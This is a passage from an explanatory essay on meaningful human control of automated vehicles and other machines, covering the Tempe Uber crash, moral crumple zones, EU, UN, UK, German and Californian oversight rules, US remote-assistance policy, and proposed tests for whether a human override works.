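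Supporters of near-time decisions can reply that a person on the spot may notice something nobody foresaw. An attentive operator in Tempe could have seen a pedestrian the designers had not provided for. But being present does not guarantee control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. Live supervision is worth keeping where there is time for it. On Qantas flight 72 there was no time, so only earlier decisions about the software could have protected the passengers.

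The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons count. A passenger may be in a hurry while a pedestrian wants the car to slow down. For automated cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give priority to traffic law, with some room for unwritten road conventions. They accept that a system can satisfy both conditions and still serve a bad purpose. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found existing formulations of the idea ambiguous and tried to make it easier for designers to apply.

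### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen when a person has responsibility without control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technological system at that person's expense, according to EPIC's summary of the idea. This can happen accidentally or intentionally. An Observer column republished on Memex places the Tempe operator in this position, along with the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner.

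Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over the Tempe crash, although the company had set the braking limits and programmed the one-second pause with no alarm. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

One objection to Elish's account is that an operator with limited control still has some. The NTSB named the Tempe operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing factors. It can be fair to hold an operator partly responsible, but not to treat their mistake as the whole explanation. Freeing supervisors from all responsibility would remove one reason to stay alert, but the threat of punishment can't enable people to watch a reliable machine for hours without losing attention.

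The tracing condition could produce a moral crumple zone if a company trains an employee to sign for a system and then blames that employee when the system fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven anticipate part of this problem, since they want tracing to identify people able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame afterwards. A practical check is whether the person who signed could have delayed the launch or lowered the machine's top speed.

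Crash statistics can shift responsibility in a similar way. Senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA to ask whether it had evaluated how Tesla counts crashes that happen after its Full Self-Driving system disengages. According to Markey's office, Tesla uses a five-second window for its safety figures, while the federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a car that is already heading for trouble and crashes eight seconds later, only the federal window includes the crash. A longer window also includes some crashes that the driver caused, so neither window establishes the cause of an individual crash.

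### What the rules demand

The main European, British and Californian rules apply to different kinds of supervisor:

| Rule | Who must be able to intervene | Time given | If nobody responds or the link fails | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned to oversee the system | No figure | No specific rule, but people must be able to stop the system in a safe state | Not covered by the article |
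| UN Regulation 157 | The driver, in the driver's seat | Normally at least 10 s after a takeover request | The car brings itself to a stop | Left to national law |
| German remote-driving ordinance | A remote driver at a control station | No handover period, because the person drives throughout | The vehicle puts itself in a minimal risk condition | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault, and the remote driver if at fault |
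| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A "user-in-charge" in the car, or a licensed operator if the car needs no such user | Set for each authorised system | The car must deal safely with a user who does not respond | The insurer pays the victim first and can recover the money from others |
| California's driverless testing rules of 2018 | A licensed remote operator | No figure | The car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition | Ordinary liability law, with at least $5 million of cover |

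Under the EU rule, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page (law as of 27 July 2026), people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The stop must leave the system in a safe state. A button that freezes a surgical robot while its instrument is pulling on tissue would arguably not be enough.

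Article 14 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy, so a stop button alone seems unlikely to comply for a very fast machine. The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is workable because the decision can usually wait. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

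Critics doubt that assigning a supervisor achieves much by itself. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that people treat human oversight as "a panacea", although supervisors often can't tell how a model reached its result. Article 14 addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but it only requires that supervisors can remain aware of it, which doesn't give them more time or better information.

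Companies do not have to comply yet. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws, but requires the EU to take the Act's oversight rules into account when it adds AI requirements to those laws. Article 14 therefore does not directly govern the driver of an automated car.

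UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, and since 2023 it has allowed them to drive at up to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself, and it should generally brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m in those ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s².

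Ten seconds is slightly longer than 8.65 seconds, the sum of Liang and colleagues' average takeover time and buffer. Some drivers need longer, so the automatic stop is essential. Regulation 157 gives the driver a role in planned or gradual handovers, but the ten seconds don't apply to an imminent collision, which the car must try to avoid by itself.

The UK Act partly protects the person in the car from becoming a moral crumple zone. While an authorised system is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. After a takeover request, the car must continue to drive safely for a set transition period. The immunity ends with that period, even if the user has not taken control. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether the period gives slow but reasonable users enough time to take over. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force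 in the second half of 2027.

Germany's remote-driving ordinance, which took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial, treats the person at the control station as the vehicle's driver. This makes clear who is in charge, but it also makes that person liable for a vehicle they control over a delayed link. The vehicle's keeper shares the liability. The ordinance allows remote driving only in approved areas.

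Under California's 2018 testing rules, the remote operator of a driverless car monitors it and can talk to its passengers, but need not be able to drive it. A revision the state proposed in 2025 distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. Police had no driver to fine when a driverless car broke a traffic rule, but since July 2026 a separate state law has let them issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

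The newest international rules cover cars that may have no driver at all. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted a regulation and a matching global technical regulation for automated driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists what the draft of the global regulation covered:

- the system's ability to carry out the driving task
- safe interaction between the system and its users
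- the manufacturer's safety management and its testing methods
- a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe
- monitoring after the cars are on the road.

Most of these duties fall on the manufacturer before a journey begins, which fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view of control better than a rule about reaction times does. The US voted for the global regulation along with China, Japan and Europe, but the regulation does not become American law until NHTSA adopts its own rules.

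### The call for American rules on remote assistance

No US federal standard governs remote assistance. After the Senate inquiry found wide differences in latency and staffing, Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA on 31 March 2026 asking it to investigate. He described remote assistance as a possible safety backup that needs proper oversight. The same day, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a forthcoming bill that would set reporting requirements and standards for latency and for the assistants' location and qualifications.

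On 10 March, NHTSA began work on binding performance requirements for automated driving. In July, it announced that it was also updating its guidance for developers for the first time since 2017. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists remote assistance among the guidance's topics but contains no latency limit. The guidance will not be mandatory, but the law firm Sidley expects it to have some effect because it could show what the regulator considers an unreasonable risk and so influence investigations (Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)).

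NHTSA has imposed one firm condition, which requires Zoox to keep all of its remote operators in the United States (Carrier Management, 2026). It applies only to Zoox, so it does not affect Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. The condition is part of an exemption granted in July that lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, although they do not meet every federal vehicle standard. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems.

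Congress has been considering a similar rule for lorries. Under the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill introduced in the House in May 2026, remote drivers and assistants who perform the driving task would need a commercial driving licence and have to work in the US or its territories. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* explains that the manufacturer of a level 4 or 5 lorry would take on the driver's duties for the driving task. But the bill deliberately leaves liability for a crash to the courts. It had passed committee by the end of July, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

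### Five tests of an override

A legal right to intervene helps only if the person can use it. Designers and regulators can check this with five tests, each addressing a failure in the accidents and experiments described earlier.

For human override to be meaningful, the slowest users the design relies on must have time to finish a correction before harm occurs. That time starts at the machine's error and includes any delay in the communication link. Participants in a trial should not know when the failure is coming, and the results must include people who never responded.

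To override a machine meaningfully, a person needs evidence that does not come solely from the machine's own judgement. A test can present a mixture of correct and incorrect machine decisions and count how often people accept wrong decisions and how often they overrule right ones. Wrongly overruling the machine matters because the remote assistant in Austin turned a correct stop into a violation. For remote work, the test should include delayed, blurred and frozen video.

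Meaningful override requires authority. The person's command has to take effect in time, and no other function may cancel it, as happened to the Qantas captain, or immediately repeat the error. Full authority isn't always safe, however. A person should be able to redirect an unstable machine such as the X-29 without disabling the system that keeps it stable. Authority also depends on the workplace, so an employer must not penalise an assistant for keeping a car waiting.

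People need regular practice with the failures they are supposed to handle, including the alarms that accompany them, which the 737 MAX simulator tests left out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also call for research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part, and for new training and licensing where they are not. A single lesson on the day someone buys a car can't replace regular practice for an emergency that may come years later.

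The last test is whether the machine reaches a safe state when nobody responds. Engineers can disconnect the link, leave the takeover request unanswered or have the supervisor give no answer, and then observe where the machine ends up. They should repeat the test where stopping is dangerous, such as just before a railway crossing or with another car close behind.

An override that fails any one of these tests is useless, so moderately good results on each are not enough. Suppose people have enough time to respond to 95% of the machine's errors and judge the situation correctly in 90% of those cases. Their command then prevails 99% of the time, and they carry it out properly in 95% of the cases where it does. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 80%, so the machine must handle the remaining fifth of its errors safely by itself.

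### Overriding the machine in advance

A person who can't pass the time test during an emergency may still control the machine by setting its limits beforehand, most directly by capping its speed or force. In Santa Monica, for instance, someone who knew the school's timetable could have extended the nearby 15 mph limit along the whole queue of parents' cars. By the earlier arithmetic, the Waymo car could then have stopped in time.

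Choosing where a machine may go is another form of advance override. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't safely deal with pedestrians and cyclists. Authorities can also close an area at short notice. California's new law requires companies to direct their driverless cars away from an emergency within two minutes of receiving an official message. A federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would allow similar closures for up to 72 hours and require companies to run a hotline with a 30-second response standard. NHTSA had warned developers in July 2026 of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services.

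Two minutes is a quick response for an organisation, but a car at 35 mph (56 km/h) travels almost 1.9 km in that time. A closure can keep distant cars away, but a car already turning into the street has to recognise the fire engines and stop without any message.

A company can set specific stop conditions, such as requiring its cars to stay behind a school bus while the stop arms are out, or a surgical robot to hold still if its newest command is more than 200 ms old. For each one, somebody has to choose the threshold and decide who may change it and what allows the machine to start again. Recording each decision and who made it would help to satisfy the tracing condition and make it harder to blame whoever happened to be on duty.

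Limits set in advance can go out of date, and new software can undermine them, as happened with Waymo's stops for school buses. So a company has to repeat its tests after every software update and check its limits against near misses as well as crashes. If supervisors repeatedly have to intervene at the same junction, the company can lower its vehicles' maximum speed there or take the junction off the route.
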